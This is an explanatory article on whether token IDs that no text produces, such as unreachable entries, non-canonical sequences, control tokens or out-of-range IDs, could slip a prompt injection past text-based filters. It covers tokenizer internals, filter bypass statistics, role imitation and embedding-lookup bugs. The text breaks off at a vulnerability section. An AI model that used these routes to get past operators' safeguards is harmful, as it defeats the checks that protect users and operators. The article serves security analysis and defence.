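# Token IDs that no text produces: can they carry a prompt injection past a text filter?

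## What happens between a prompt's text and the model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a sequence of integers. Each integer is a token ID, which stands for one token, usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. During training, the model learns which IDs tend to follow others. Chatbot users see only text because the serving stack (the API server, the tokenizer, a scheduler and the inference engine that runs the model) converts their text to token IDs and the model's IDs back to text.

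The operators of such systems try to keep harmful or deceptive prompts away from the model, and many of their safeguards work on text. A text filter is any check that examines a prompt as text before it reaches the model, from a list of banned words to a classifier model that scores each prompt for signs of an attack. If an attacker could send the stack token IDs instead of text, including IDs or combinations that no text would ever produce, the filter might have nothing to check. Whether that happens depends on what each stage of the stack does. The short message "What is 2 + 2?" is enough to show the stages. OpenAI uses it as the basic example in its guide to harmony, the chat format of its gpt-oss models.

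### Where the filter sits

The message arrives as 14 characters of Unicode, the standard that gives every character in the world's major scripts its own number. In the simplest arrangement, the text filter receives the message at this point and either blocks it or lets it pass. Other material reaches the model without going through the user's message box. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists retrieved documents, tool outputs and third-party APIs among these channels. An operator who filters only what users type leaves them unchecked.

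*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) separates black-box detectors, which have no access to the protected model's internals, from white-box detectors, which use its activations (the numbers the network computes internally) or its attention (the weights by which it relates one token to another). A white-box detector works on the input the model received, whatever its form, so the doubt about token IDs concerns detectors that see only text.

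These filters can be beaten even with ordinary text. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks until something worked. Fixed attacks succeeded 26% of the time against the filter model PromptGuard and never against another, Model Armor. Automated attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 94% of the time against PromptGuard and 90% against Model Armor. A patient attacker may therefore not need token IDs that no text produces, so the question is whether those IDs offer an additional route, perhaps one that takes less effort.

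### From characters to token IDs

After the message passes the filter, a chat template adds markers that show who is speaking, and a tokenizer turns the result into integers. This section explains the tokenizer first because it makes the template easier to follow.

The GPT models and Llama 2 use byte-pair encoding, a compression method that builds a vocabulary by merging. The algorithm looks for the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in some training text, replaces that pair everywhere with one new symbol, and starts again. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, work through it on the string aaabdaaabac:

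1. The pair aa becomes Z, which gives ZabdZabac.
2. The pair ab becomes Y, which gives ZYdZYac.
3. The pair ZY becomes X, which gives XdXac.

Three merges have shortened the text from 11 symbols to 5 and enlarged the vocabulary from four symbols to seven. A real tokenizer does the same on a larger scale, starting from bytes instead of letters. UTF-8, the most common encoding of Unicode, writes each character as one to four bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, made up of 256 byte tokens, 50,000 tokens created by merges, and one marker for the end of a document.

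A tokenizer that starts from bytes can encode any text, because a character that was never merged into a single token remains as several byte tokens. SentencePiece, the Google library that Meta used for Llama 2, can also encode any text, but it merges whole characters and falls back to bytes only for rare ones. A Korean syllable missing from the vocabulary, for example, becomes three byte tokens. When Karpathy and Turgutlu switched the fallback off, their tokenizer turned an entire Korean greeting into a row of zeros. Zero is the ID for "unknown", so the model would have received no information about which characters had been there.

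To encode new text, the tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them. With the toy vocabulary above, aaab always becomes Zab, then ZY, then X. But X is one of six sequences that spell aaab. The others are ZY, Zab, aZb, aaY and the four plain letters. The sequence the tokenizer produces for a given text is called canonical, and any other sequence that spells the same text is non-canonical.

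Decoding is simpler. The tokenizer looks up the bytes for each ID, joins them and reads the result as UTF-8. Karpathy and Turgutlu point out that encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original text, but decoding a sequence of token IDs and then encoding the result may not return the original IDs. Some sequences of IDs cannot be produced by encoding any text. Their example is the byte with value 128, which cannot begin a character in UTF-8. A decoder that receives it alone either reports an error or, more usually, prints a replacement symbol.

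Production tokenizers add steps before and after the merging. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documents a four-step process: a normalizer may rewrite the text, a pre-tokenizer cuts it into word-like chunks, the merging model splits the chunks further and assigns IDs, and a post-processor adds any tokens the format requires. The normalizer in its code example lowercases the text, so decoding the IDs can't restore capital letters. The chunking limits what can merge. OpenAI introduced it in GPT-2 after finding that plain byte-pair encoding used separate vocabulary slots for "dog" with a full stop, "dog" with an exclamation mark and other such variants.

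### Control tokens and the chat template

The text fragments that a tokenizer produces don't indicate who wrote what. Developers add that information with control tokens, also called special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for structure, such as the start of a system turn or the end of a message. GPT-2's end-of-document marker was an early example.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model, like any other language model of this type, only continues a sequence of tokens, so it receives a conversation only as a formatted sequence. Application code holds the chat as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The chat template converts this list into the format the model was trained on, and Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains that the template is an attribute of the tokenizer. Even two chat models built on the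 same base model, Mistral-7B, mark their turns with different tokens, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones would make performance drastically worse. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says that inference providers must map every API request to the harmony format before the model receives it.

The layout below shows the sample message in harmony format. OpenAI prints the list of IDs and the matching text without pairing them item by item, so the ordinary words here were matched to IDs by lining up the two. Two of the IDs below do not appear in OpenAI's sample.

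| Piece of the prompt | Token ID | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| marker: a message starts | 200006 | template |
| "user" | not in the sample | template |
| marker: the content starts | 200008 | template |
| "What" | 4827 | caller |
| " is" | 382 | caller |
| a space | 220 | caller |
| "2" | 17 | caller |
| " +" | 659 | caller |
| a space | 220 | caller |
| "2" | 17 | caller |
| "?" | not in the sample | caller |
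| marker: the message ends | 200007 | template |
| marker: a message starts | 200006 | template |
| "assistant" | 173781 | template |

The question mark has no entry because in OpenAI's sample a quotation mark follows it, and the two merge into a single token, 16842. Neighbouring characters can therefore change the IDs a text produces. The last two rows are the generation prompt, which opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face cautions that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering.

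Harmony has five roles, which OpenAI ranks in this order when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. What most people call the system prompt goes under "developer". The model learns this ranking in training, and no mechanism enforces it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, whose work Willison summarises, rewrote attack text so that it looked less like what a given role normally contains but would still mean the same to a human reader. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The model was evidently judging who was speaking partly by style, whatever the role markers indicated. Genuine control tokens are therefore a weaker barrier than they look, since an attacker can sometimes imitate a role without forging a token.

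Control tokens also bypass the merging. Karpathy and Turgutlu describe how OpenAI's tiktoken library scans the text for the spelling of each registered marker and replaces it with the corresponding ID. They add that a stack should not do this to text from users, since an attacker can type the spelling too. When turning IDs back into text, Hugging Face's decoder leaves out special tokens unless the programmer asks for them. If the tokenizer has registered harmony's markers as special, the sequence in the table decodes by default to "userWhat is 2 + 2?assistant". This output omits the four of the template's six pieces that give the prompt its structure.

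### The embedding table

The inference engine now has a list of integers, and it first looks up each one in the embedding table. This table is a matrix with V rows, one vector per token ID. ID 4827, for example, selects the row with that index. The selected vectors then go into the network's layers. Training has tuned the numbers in each row, so at this stage the row holds all the model's information about that token. When developers add a control token to a finished model, they append a row of small random numbers and train it until it carries the intended meaning.

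The model doesn't use the characters of the message from here on. The lookup also doesn't use any record of where an ID came from, so 200006 selects the same row and yields the same vector whether the template inserted it or it came from somewhere else.

### Prompt injection and jailbreak

A prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows untrusted content as an instruction. In a jailbreak, the caller defeats the model's own restrictions, for example to obtain text that its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He ties injection to the joining of trusted and untrusted strings, in definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. He took the name from SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. The US standards agency NIST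 classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks, which Willison called a misclassification.

Damianakis and Psounis define the distinction more formally. They write a model's context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data the system pulls in, such as web pages, tool outputs and stored memories. Direct injection places the attacker's text in u, while indirect injection places it in d. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks only the shop's rules. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak, and on their definition it cannot be an injection, because there is no trusted instruction to override. Many attacks are both injections and jailbreaks.

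*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) attributes prompt injection to instructions and data sharing one context window with no cryptographically enforced separation. The operator's rules and a stranger's email both reach the model as vectors from the same embedding table. The only signs that they differ in authority are the control tokens around them and whatever the model has learned to infer from the wording.

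Whether an attacker can choose token IDs depends on which part of the input they control. A jailbreaker is typically the user, who controls the model's input directly (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). An indirect injector has to leave instructions in a page, email or document and wait for an agent to retrieve it. In the threat model of *AgentVisor* (2026), this outsider can poison the retrieved content but can't change the agent, its system instruction or its tools. The outsider therefore supplies only characters, which the operator's tokenizer converts to IDs. A caller, who composes the request, can also choose the IDs if the interface accepts integers.

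None of this affects the filter much when a prompt arrives as text. The tokenizer always converts a given text to the same sequence of IDs, so a filter that approves "What is 2 + 2?" has in effect approved 4827, 382 and the rest. But if IDs enter the stack below the tokenizer, the filter has either no text to check or only text that some component decoded from the IDs. Decoding can drop control tokens, print a replacement symbol for stray bytes and give ZY and X the same spelling, so the decoded text may not show exactly which IDs the model receives.

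## Which token IDs and token sequences can no text produce?

A caller who can submit token IDs can send more sequences than one who can send only text. The number and form of these extra sequences depend on the tokenizer and how the operator configures it.

### Reachable IDs and reachable sequences

Let enc stand for encoding and dec for decoding, each with the deployed tokenizer's settings. A token ID x is reachable if enc(s) contains x for some valid Unicode string s. A sequence of IDs σ is reachable if enc(s) equals σ for some such s. Any sequence that contains an unreachable ID is unreachable. A sequence of reachable IDs can also be unreachable, because the encoder may never produce them in that order.

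A token sequence σ can be tested without trying every string, by decoding it, encoding the resulting text, and comparing the output with σ. If enc(dec(σ)) = σ, then the text dec(σ) produces σ, so σ is reachable. Conversely, if some text s produces σ and decoding σ returns s, then encoding s again must return σ. The test requires a decoder that returns the full text. If the decoder leaves out control tokens, even a sequence that the tokenizer has just emitted can fail the comparison.

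A toy tokenizer shows how much depends on the settings. Its embedding table has eight rows (V = 8), and it applies three merge rules in this order: a + b, b + c, a + bc.

| Token ID | Entry | A text that yields it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | "a" |
| 1 | b | "b" |
| 2 | c | "c" |
| 3 | ab | "ab" |
| 4 | bc | "bc" |
| 5 | abc | none |
| 6 | control token spelled "cc" | "cc", if the tokenizer parses control tokens |
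| 7 | padding row, no entry | none |

The text "abc" starts as [0,1,2]. The first rule joins a and b, which gives [3,2]. That leaves no separate b for the second rule and no separate a for the third, so [3,2] is the canonical sequence. Three other sequences, [0,1,2], [0,4] and [5], also decode to "abc".

No text produces ID 5. Only the rule a + bc creates it, and that rule applies only when an a comes directly before a bc. The text there would have to read "abc", but the first rule would already have joined the a to the b. Ordinary byte-pair training could not have learned a + bc, because the pair never occurs in the training text after the first merge. Someone must have added the entry afterwards, and many unreachable entries in real tokenizers were also added this way.

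Merge skipping, a setting described in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), can make ID 5 reachable. If a whole chunk of text matches a vocabulary entry, the tokenizer emits that entry and ignores the merge rules. With merge skipping on, "abc" encodes to [5], and [3,2] becomes non-canonical. Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo use merge skipping by default, while Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2 do not.

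Control-token parsing is another such setting. Turning it on changes the encoding of "cc" from [2,2] to [6]. It also changes the encoding of "bcc" from [4,2] to [1,6], because the tokenizer cuts out the control token before it merges anything. An operator may parse control tokens in the chat template but not in the user's message, in which case only the operator's text can produce ID 6.

With both settings off, 39 of the toy's 64 possible two-ID sequences contain ID 5, 6 or 7, so they are unreachable. Of the remaining 25, the encoder never emits [0,1], [0,4] or [1,2], because it would merge them differently. That leaves 22 sequences that some text produces.

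### Six kinds of input without a text

Input that no text produces falls into six kinds. The last column below shows what a text filter would receive if it read the decoded prompt.

| Kind | Toy example | What decoding returns |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary entry that the encoder never emits | [5] | "abc" |
| Control token, with parsing off | [6] | "cc", or nothing if the decoder leaves out control tokens |
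| Padding row | [7] | no entry to look up |
| Out-of-range ID | [8] or [−1] | no entry to look up |
| Non-canonical sequence of reachable IDs | [0,1,2] or [0,4] | "abc" |
| Sequence whose bytes are not valid UTF-8 | none, as the toy has no byte tokens | an error or a replacement symbol |

Researchers do not all define these categories the same way. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025), a study of models that turn texts into vectors, calls an ID unreachable only if it decodes without an error and its text then encodes to something else. It puts IDs that cause a decoding error in a separate "undecodable" class. Some undecodable IDs appear in the encoding of ordinary text, as the example of a Hindi letter below shows, so that class mixes reachable and unreachable IDs.

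Padding rows are easy to confuse with reserved entries, but they have no spelling. *From Where Words Come* (2026) covers both in its analysis of coding models. CodeGemma's tokenizer lists reserved entries marked as unused, which have a name and therefore a spelling. Qwen 2.5 Coder has padding rows, which are embedding vectors beyond the end of its known vocabulary. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) distinguishes the padded vocabulary size in the model's configuration file from the 151,665 tokens that the Qwen team reports, of which 151,643 are regular tokens and 22 are control tokens. No tokenizer setting makes a padding row reachable, because the tokenizer has no string to match. The model will still fetch the row's vector if it receives the ID, which it can't do for an out-of-range ID because no row exists.

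Non-canonical sequences can consist entirely of ordinary IDs. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives examples from GPT-2. The word "the" has the single ID 1169, but the IDs 400 ("th") and 68 ("e") also spell it. The canonical sequence isn't always the shortest one. GPT-2 could spell "Thinging" with two IDs, for "Th" and "inging", but its encoder doesn't look for the longest match and emits three, for "T", "hing" and "ing".

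Sequences with invalid bytes can also consist of reachable IDs. In *UTF-8 Plumbing*, Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) show how cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer, encodes the letter अ, which UTF-8 writes as three bytes, E0 A4 85 in hexadecimal. The tokenizer emits one token for E0 A4 and another for 85, so both IDs are reachable. But neither E0 A4 alone nor 85 followed by E0 A4 is valid UTF-8, so no text produces either of those token sequences. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with a token that is not valid UTF-8 can form invalid sequences, since that token alone is an invalid sequence. They were studying what models generate, but their proof depends only on the vocabulary, so it also applies to input.

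Some bytes cannot occur in text, whatever surrounds them. Only 243 of the 256 possible byte values appear in Firestone and colleagues' table of valid UTF-8 sequences. If a vocabulary has tokens for the other 13, no text can produce them.

### Why part of a sequence may not settle the question

*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) states a theorem that a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever token comes after it, so any sequence that begins with a non-canonical one is also unreachable. The theorem covers byte-pair encoding and two other common methods, Unigram and WordPiece. Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, prove an equivalent statement for byte-pair encoding, that cutting tokens off the end of a canonical sequence leaves a canonical sequence.

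The rule has two exceptions in practice. The first occurs when merge skipping is on. The toy tokenizer then encodes "abc" as [5], so [3,2] is non-canonical. But "abca" matches no vocabulary entry, so the tokenizer uses its merge rules and emits [3,2,0]. Adding a token has made a non-canonical sequence canonical. The second exception occurs when a token ends partway through a character. The token for the bytes E0 A4 is invalid alone but becomes part of a valid letter when the byte 85 follows. A program that checks a prompt piece by piece can therefore reject the beginning of a sequence that ordinary text produces.

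### How many sequences spell the same text

A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters. A segmentation may or may not cut at each gap, so there are at most 2^(n−1) segmentations. The toy vocabulary contains the pieces for all four segmentations of "abc": a|b|c, ab|c, a|bc and abc.

Most vocabularies lack some of the pieces, which lowers the number. To get the exact number, let N(i) be the number of ways to spell the first i characters, with N(0) = 1. N(i) is the sum of N(i − k) over all vocabulary entries that match the text ending at position i, where k is the length of the entry. For "abc" this gives N(1) = 1, N(2) = 2 and N(3) = 4. The text "abcabc" has 16 spellings out of a possible 32, because no entry spans the "ca" in the middle. Excluding the unreachable ID 5 leaves nine spellings, one canonical and eight non-canonical.

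*Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that the number of segmentations still grows exponentially with the length of the text. The 14-character sample message "What is 2 + 2?" has up to 8,192 segmentations, and the encoder emits only one of them. For a tokenizer that works on bytes, length is measured in bytes, so अ, which takes three bytes in UTF-8, has up to four segmentations.

Non-canonical sequences are by far the most numerous of the six kinds. They can occur even if the vocabulary has no defects, so removing every unreachable entry would not eliminate them.

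### Fishing for Magikarp

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), the best-known survey of defective vocabulary entries, examined 24 open-weight models. The title alludes to SolidGoldMagikarp, an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary that became notorious for causing unwanted behaviour in models. Researchers call such entries glitch tokens, but Land and Bartolo prefer "under-trained" because the usual cause is that the token appeared rarely or never during training.

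Land and Bartolo first tested whether text could produce each vocabulary entry. The test decodes the entry to a string, encodes the string again, and checks whether the original ID comes back. It doesn't work for a token that holds only part of a character, because there is no string to encode, so they did not count these tokens as unreachable. They also listed control tokens separately, even when input cleaning might make them unreachable.

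The largest result of this kind came from Cohere's Command R, where more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable. The model's weights showed that all of them were untrained. In the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, the vocabulary includes a token for every byte as well as tokens for ordinary characters. A plain letter therefore has two IDs, and the tokenizer always uses the character token, so the byte token is unreachable. These duplicates can also raise the number of ID sequences for a text above 2^(n−1), because each letter that forms its own token can have either ID.

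Some unreachable entries have been trained. The language model OLMo had more than 200 unreachable entries for combinations of spaces and line breaks, because other entries for runs of spaces took precedence. Training statistics indicated that many of the unreachable entries had appeared in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the tokenizers library. Text can apparently produce an ID under one version of the library but not another, even with the same vocabulary.

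StarCoder2 had the opposite fault, in which ordinary text could produce a control token without containing that token's spelling. Its vocabulary lacked one of the bytes that valid UTF-8 uses, and the tokenizer substituted the end-of-document marker when that byte occurred in a text.

The survey's main count is of under-trained tokens, which Land and Bartolo identified in two steps. First, they ranked each model's tokens using its weights. For most models, they ranked by the length of the token's vector in the embedding table, since training tends to shrink unused vectors. If a model used the same table for input and output, they ranked by how closely a token's output vector resembled those of tokens known to be unused, such as padding rows. Second, they prompted the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability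 of 1% or more.

Typically 5–50% of the candidates failed, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Llama 3 8B had 556 confirmed tokens among 2,540 candidates, and Gemma 2B had 3,161 among 5,117. The 2% cut-off missed little in OLMo, the one model where Land and Bartolo tested every eligible token. The full test confirmed 191 tokens, and the shorter one confirmed 175.

The 0.1–1% share does not directly measure unreachable IDs, because Land and Bartolo removed those, along with the partial characters, before they looked for under-trained tokens. The share consists largely of tokens that anyone can type. SolidGoldMagikarp itself is reachable, so an attacker can type it.

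### How a vocabulary acquires unreachable entries

Most of the documented cases began when someone changed a tokenizer after it was trained. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that many developers reuse an existing tokenizer by default. If it handles a language poorly, developers often train a second tokenizer on that language and append its entries to the first. Purason and colleagues show why this wastes entries. If the old tokenizer splits "information" into "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" doesn't change how that word is split, because the old merge rules still run first.

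They measured the effect in 70 languages. When they added 1,000 entries to Llama 3's tokenizer this way, an average of 4.5% were unreachable through merges. With 32,000 added entries, the share rose to 10.2%. When they instead continued the original training on the new language, so that each new merge built on the existing ones, no entries were unreachable.

Removing entries from a tokenizer can make more tokens unreachable than adding entries does. If a developer deletes an intermediate piece, the tokenizer may no longer be able to build the longer tokens that depend on it. In their most extreme test, Purason and colleagues removed 112,000 entries from Llama 3's tokenizer by frequency alone, then refilled the vocabulary with entries from a separate Estonian tokenizer. This left 37,637 entries unreachable, roughly 29% of the vocabulary. When they removed only tokens that no other token depended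 on, and refilled the vocabulary by continuing the tokenizer's training, no entries were unreachable.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, ran into the same problem while trying to repair glitch tokens. They deleted the merge rule for "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B. "Infrastructure" stayed in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer had used the deleted merge to build it, and now split the word into three tokens.

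Splitting text into chunks before merging can also make a token unreachable. Land and Bartolo found special tokens for HTML tags in Gemma and Yi that initially appeared unreachable because the tokenizer split the tags apart first. Google's Gemma team released a fix after their report. StableLM2 inherited tokens for multi-digit numbers and then added a rule that separates digits, which should have made those tokens unreachable. However, because of a configuration error, one version of the tokenizer still produced them.

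Tokens that are rarely used for other reasons do not belong in the count of unreachable ones. *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Kentucky", which a tokenizer may build from "K" and "entucky". The vocabulary then has to keep "entucky", although it hardly ever appears outside the full word. A user can still produce that token by typing the fragment alone. A token can also be rare because of the model's training data. GPT-2 and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 Medium and 200 in GPT-J. They suggest that GPT-J's training data differed more from the text used to build the tokenizer.

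### Counts on newer models

The decode-and-re-encode test left tokens with partial characters unexamined. Purason and colleagues covered them with a self-tokenization test, which applies the merge rules to each entry's raw bytes, with preprocessing and merge skipping turned off. If the result is anything other than the entry itself, merging can't produce that entry in any text. If the entry did appear in the encoding of some longer text, no merge could have crossed its edges, because it would not have survived as a separate token. The merges inside it would then be the same ones that the tokenizer performs on the entry alone, which don't produce the entry.

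A token can pass the test even if no text produces it, for example because the chunking step always splits its string before merging begins. Tokens for bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8 also pass.

Of the 128,256 entries in Llama 3's standard tokenizer, 588 (about 0.46%) fail. Llama 3 uses merge skipping by default, so text can produce some of these in practice.

Tang and colleagues asked ten models, including some from 2026, to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it and count its characters. They labelled an entry a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. The share ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in the older Mistral-7B, with 13.75% in Gemma-4-31B and 13.20% in GLM-4.7-Flash. These figures are not directly comparable with Land and Bartolo's 0.1–1%, because the test is far broader. For 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens in each model, the model failed only to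 count the characters. If only repetition failures are included, the share for Qwen3.8-27B falls to 6.8%.

A count of glitch tokens doesn't measure how many IDs are unreachable. In the study, the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters had 22,026 glitch tokens, and the one with 70 billion had 15,878. Both use the same tokenizer, so under the same settings they have the same unreachable IDs. The counts differ because one model handles the tokens it receives better than the other.

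Tang and colleagues' repair also changes which IDs text can deliver to the model. Their software leaves the tokenizer unchanged but replaces certain glitch tokens in its output with other IDs that spell the same bytes. The model then receives ordinary text as a non-canonical sequence, and the replaced IDs no longer reach it from text. An operator who installs such a patch has to check the patched output, rather than the tokenizer's, to determine which IDs text can deliver.

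An operator can get a first count of unreachable entries without running the model. The self-tokenization test uses only the tokenizer, so anyone who has the tokenizer files for a 2026 model can apply it.

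## How does the range of token IDs differ from the range of characters?

Characters come from a fixed range, and so do the token IDs that a model can use. A request can carry integers outside that range, but the model can use only a small fraction of the integers that fit into a request. Out-of-range IDs therefore don't give an attacker an unlimited supply of inputs that no text can match to get past a text filter.

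### One range for all text

Unicode's character numbers, called code points, run from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal, for a total of 1,114,112 according to the Unicode Consortium. Of these, 2,048 are surrogates, which exist only to let the UTF-16 format write a large code point in two halves. Surrogates never stand for characters, which leaves 1,112,064 usable values. The range is the same on every system and doesn't change when Unicode adds characters, because new characters take unassigned code points within it.

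UTF-8's four-byte form has room for 21 bits, or 2,097,152 values, nearly twice the size of Unicode's range, so the standard restricts which bytes may follow each other. The Unicode Consortium's table of valid byte sequences ends at F4 8F BF BF, which encodes 10FFFF (1,114,111 in decimal). The next sequence in numerical order, F4 90 80 80, would encode 1,114,112, the first number past the end of the range.

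A conforming program must treat such a sequence as an error rather than read it as a character. The standard strongly discourages silently dropping the bytes, because the text before and after them would then join and could take on a new meaning.

Whoever writes a text filter can know every possible character without knowing which model the filter protects. A conforming decoder rejects anything else before it reaches the filter.

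### One range per model

A request that carries token IDs contains a list of integers, which don't show which tokenizer they belong to. In gpt-oss, for example, 200006 is the control token that starts a message. In Qwen3, the same ID is out of range because the model has no row for it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3542* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives V as 151,936 for a small Qwen3 model.

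A 32-bit field can hold 4,294,967,296 different values. The table shows how few of them are valid.

| What the field holds | Valid values | Largest valid value | Share of all 32-bit values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a Unicode character | 1,112,064 | 1,114,111 | 0.0259% |
| a GPT-2 token ID | 50,257 | 50,256 | 0.0012% |
| a Llama 3 token ID | 128,256 | 128,255 | 0.0030% |
| a Qwen3 token ID | 151,936 | 151,935 | 0.0035% |

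The first row describes a real encoding, UTF-32, which writes each character as one 32-bit number. The standard rules out every value above 10FFFF. Characters and token IDs both use a small part of the range their storage allows, and Unicode has about seven times as many valid values as Qwen3. At each position in the prompt, Qwen3 can receive only 151,936 different vectors from its embedding table, so a prompt of n tokens has 151,936ⁿ possible forms. That number is finite, but huge for any useful n.

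Storing token IDs in a wider field does not increase the number of IDs the model accepts. In a 64-bit field, only about one value in 121 trillion would be a valid Qwen3 ID, because the model's embedding table would still have 151,936 rows.

Unlike characters, token IDs have no common rule for invalid values. The *Indexing* chapter of the Array API standard, a specification for numerical libraries, does not require a library to check whether an index lies inside an array, and it leaves the behaviour for out-of-range integers unspecified. Unicode requires an error in the equivalent case. What happens with an invalid token ID depends on the library, the hardware and sometimes how an operator has spread the model over several GPUs.

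Two models in the same product can have different ranges of valid token IDs. Bounty-hunter (2026), in *[BugFix] token2wav code out of range*, fixed a speech system in which one model passes token IDs to another. The first model had 8,448 IDs and the second only 8,193, so the first could generate IDs that had no meaning for the second. The fix is described as stopping the first model from generating IDs from 8194 upwards. Taken literally, this still allows 8193, which is invalid because the last ID in a set of 8,193 is 8192.

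### The lookup as an address calculation

The embedding table normally sits in memory as one block, with its rows end to end. To find a row, the software multiplies the token ID by the size of a row and adds the result to the address where the table starts:

address = start of table + (token ID × row size)

Suppose each row holds 1,024 numbers of two bytes each, or 2,048 bytes. A table with Qwen3's 151,936 rows then fills 311,164,928 bytes.

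| Token ID | Distance from the start, in bytes | What is there |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2,048 | memory just before the table |
| 0 | 0 | first row |
| 1,000 | 2,048,000 | row 1,000 |
| 151,935 | 311,162,880 | last row |
| 151,936 | 311,164,928 | memory just after the table |

The formula gives an address for any integer because it does not include V. Unless another instruction checks the ID against V, an out-of-range ID produces an address outside the table. An ID just past either end gives an address in neighbouring memory, which may hold other data. The largest signed 32-bit integer would give an address about 4.4 terabytes past the start of this table, where the program probably has no memory, so an unchecked read would most likely crash it.

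The comparison is simple, but reporting its result from a GPU is awkward. *Indexing Arrays*, from the documentation of Apple's array library MLX, explains that MLX doesn't check bounds because a program running on the GPU can't pass an exception back to the code that started it. It adds that checking the indices before starting the GPU program would be extremely inefficient.

The table in memory may also have slightly more rows than the V in a model's published configuration. vLLM, an open-source inference engine, rounds the number of rows up so that it can divide the table evenly between GPUs, and fills the extra rows with zeros. An example in its code rounds 1,010 rows up to 1,024. With that table on a single GPU, IDs 1,010 to 1,023 would fetch rows of zeros, and 1,024 would be the first ID without a row. Rounding to a multiple of 64, as in that example, adds no rows to Qwen3's table, because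 151,936 is already a multiple of 64.

### What an out-of-range ID can cause

The mildest result of an out-of-range ID is an error that the program can catch, so that it can refuse the request and keep running. A PyTorch forum thread, *Embeddings index out of range error*, demonstrates this with a ten-row embedding table. Indices 0, 4 and 9 work, and index 10 produces the message "index out of range in self".

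On a GPU, PyTorch may instead stop at an assertion, a condition that must hold for the GPU program to continue. The condition in the title of another forum thread, *Assertion srcIndex < srcSelectDimSize failed on GPU*, is that the index must be smaller than the size of the dimension it selects from. A contributor there warns against padding short sequences with −1 before an embedding lookup, since PyTorch raises a runtime error on both CPU and GPU. A failed GPU assertion does more damage than an ordinary error because it can leave the process unable to use the GPU, and then other users' requests fail too.

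With a table split across several GPUs, vLLM returns a vector of zeros and reports no error. Take Qwen3's table on two GPUs. The first holds rows 0 to 75,967, and the second holds the rest. The lookup then runs as follows:

1. Each GPU compares the token ID with its own range.
2. If the ID is in range, the GPU fetches the row. For ID 100,000, the second GPU fetches row 24,032 of its half.
3. If the ID is not in range, vLLM's code substitutes index 0, fetches that row, and then overwrites the result with zeros.
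4. The GPUs add their results together.

For a valid ID, one GPU contributes the vector and the other contributes zeros, so the sum is the correct row. For 151,936 or −1, both contribute zeros. The masking lets each GPU skip IDs whose rows are on the other, but it also hides IDs that have no row on either. If the table is on one GPU, vLLM skips the masking and calls PyTorch's lookup directly. The same invalid ID can therefore crash one deployment and pass unnoticed through another that runs the same software. Just before either lookup, vLLM converts the IDs to 64-bit integers, so this step doesn't cut off the leading digits of a large 32-bit ID and turn it into a small valid one.

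Other libraries also treat the same mistake differently on different hardware. In an older version of TensorFlow, the lookup raises an error on the CPU but returns a zero on the GPU, according to its documentation. Archil, in *Wrong notebook output on website*, pointed out that an example on TensorFlow's own website was supposed to fail but its printed output showed no error. A reply attributed this to the lookup function's behaviour on GPUs in version 2.16.1. MindSpore, Huawei's framework, raises an error on CPUs and GPUs, but results on Huawei's Ascend chips may be undefined.

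Some software maps an out-of-range ID back into the table. JAX, a numerical library from Google, has a setting that moves an out-of-range index to the nearest valid one, so ID 151,936 would fetch row 151,935. Under the Array API standard, negative indices count backwards from the end, as in Python. MLX does the same, and index −2 in its ten-element example returns the ninth element. A token lookup that used this convention would return the last row of the table for ID −1.

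The remaining possibility is that the program reads memory outside the table. ONNX Runtime's *Add validation for negative position_ids in EmbedLayerNorm* fixes a bug of this kind in Microsoft's inference engine. The bug involved position IDs, which record where tokens stand in the sequence but select rows from a table just as token IDs do. The old code checked only the upper limit, so a negative ID passed the check and the program read whatever was in memory before the table.

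### CVE-2026-54234: an invalid ID from inside the engine

An out-of-range ID doesn't have to come from a request. In CVE-2026-54234, vLLM produced the invalid number itself while it was handling valid requests.

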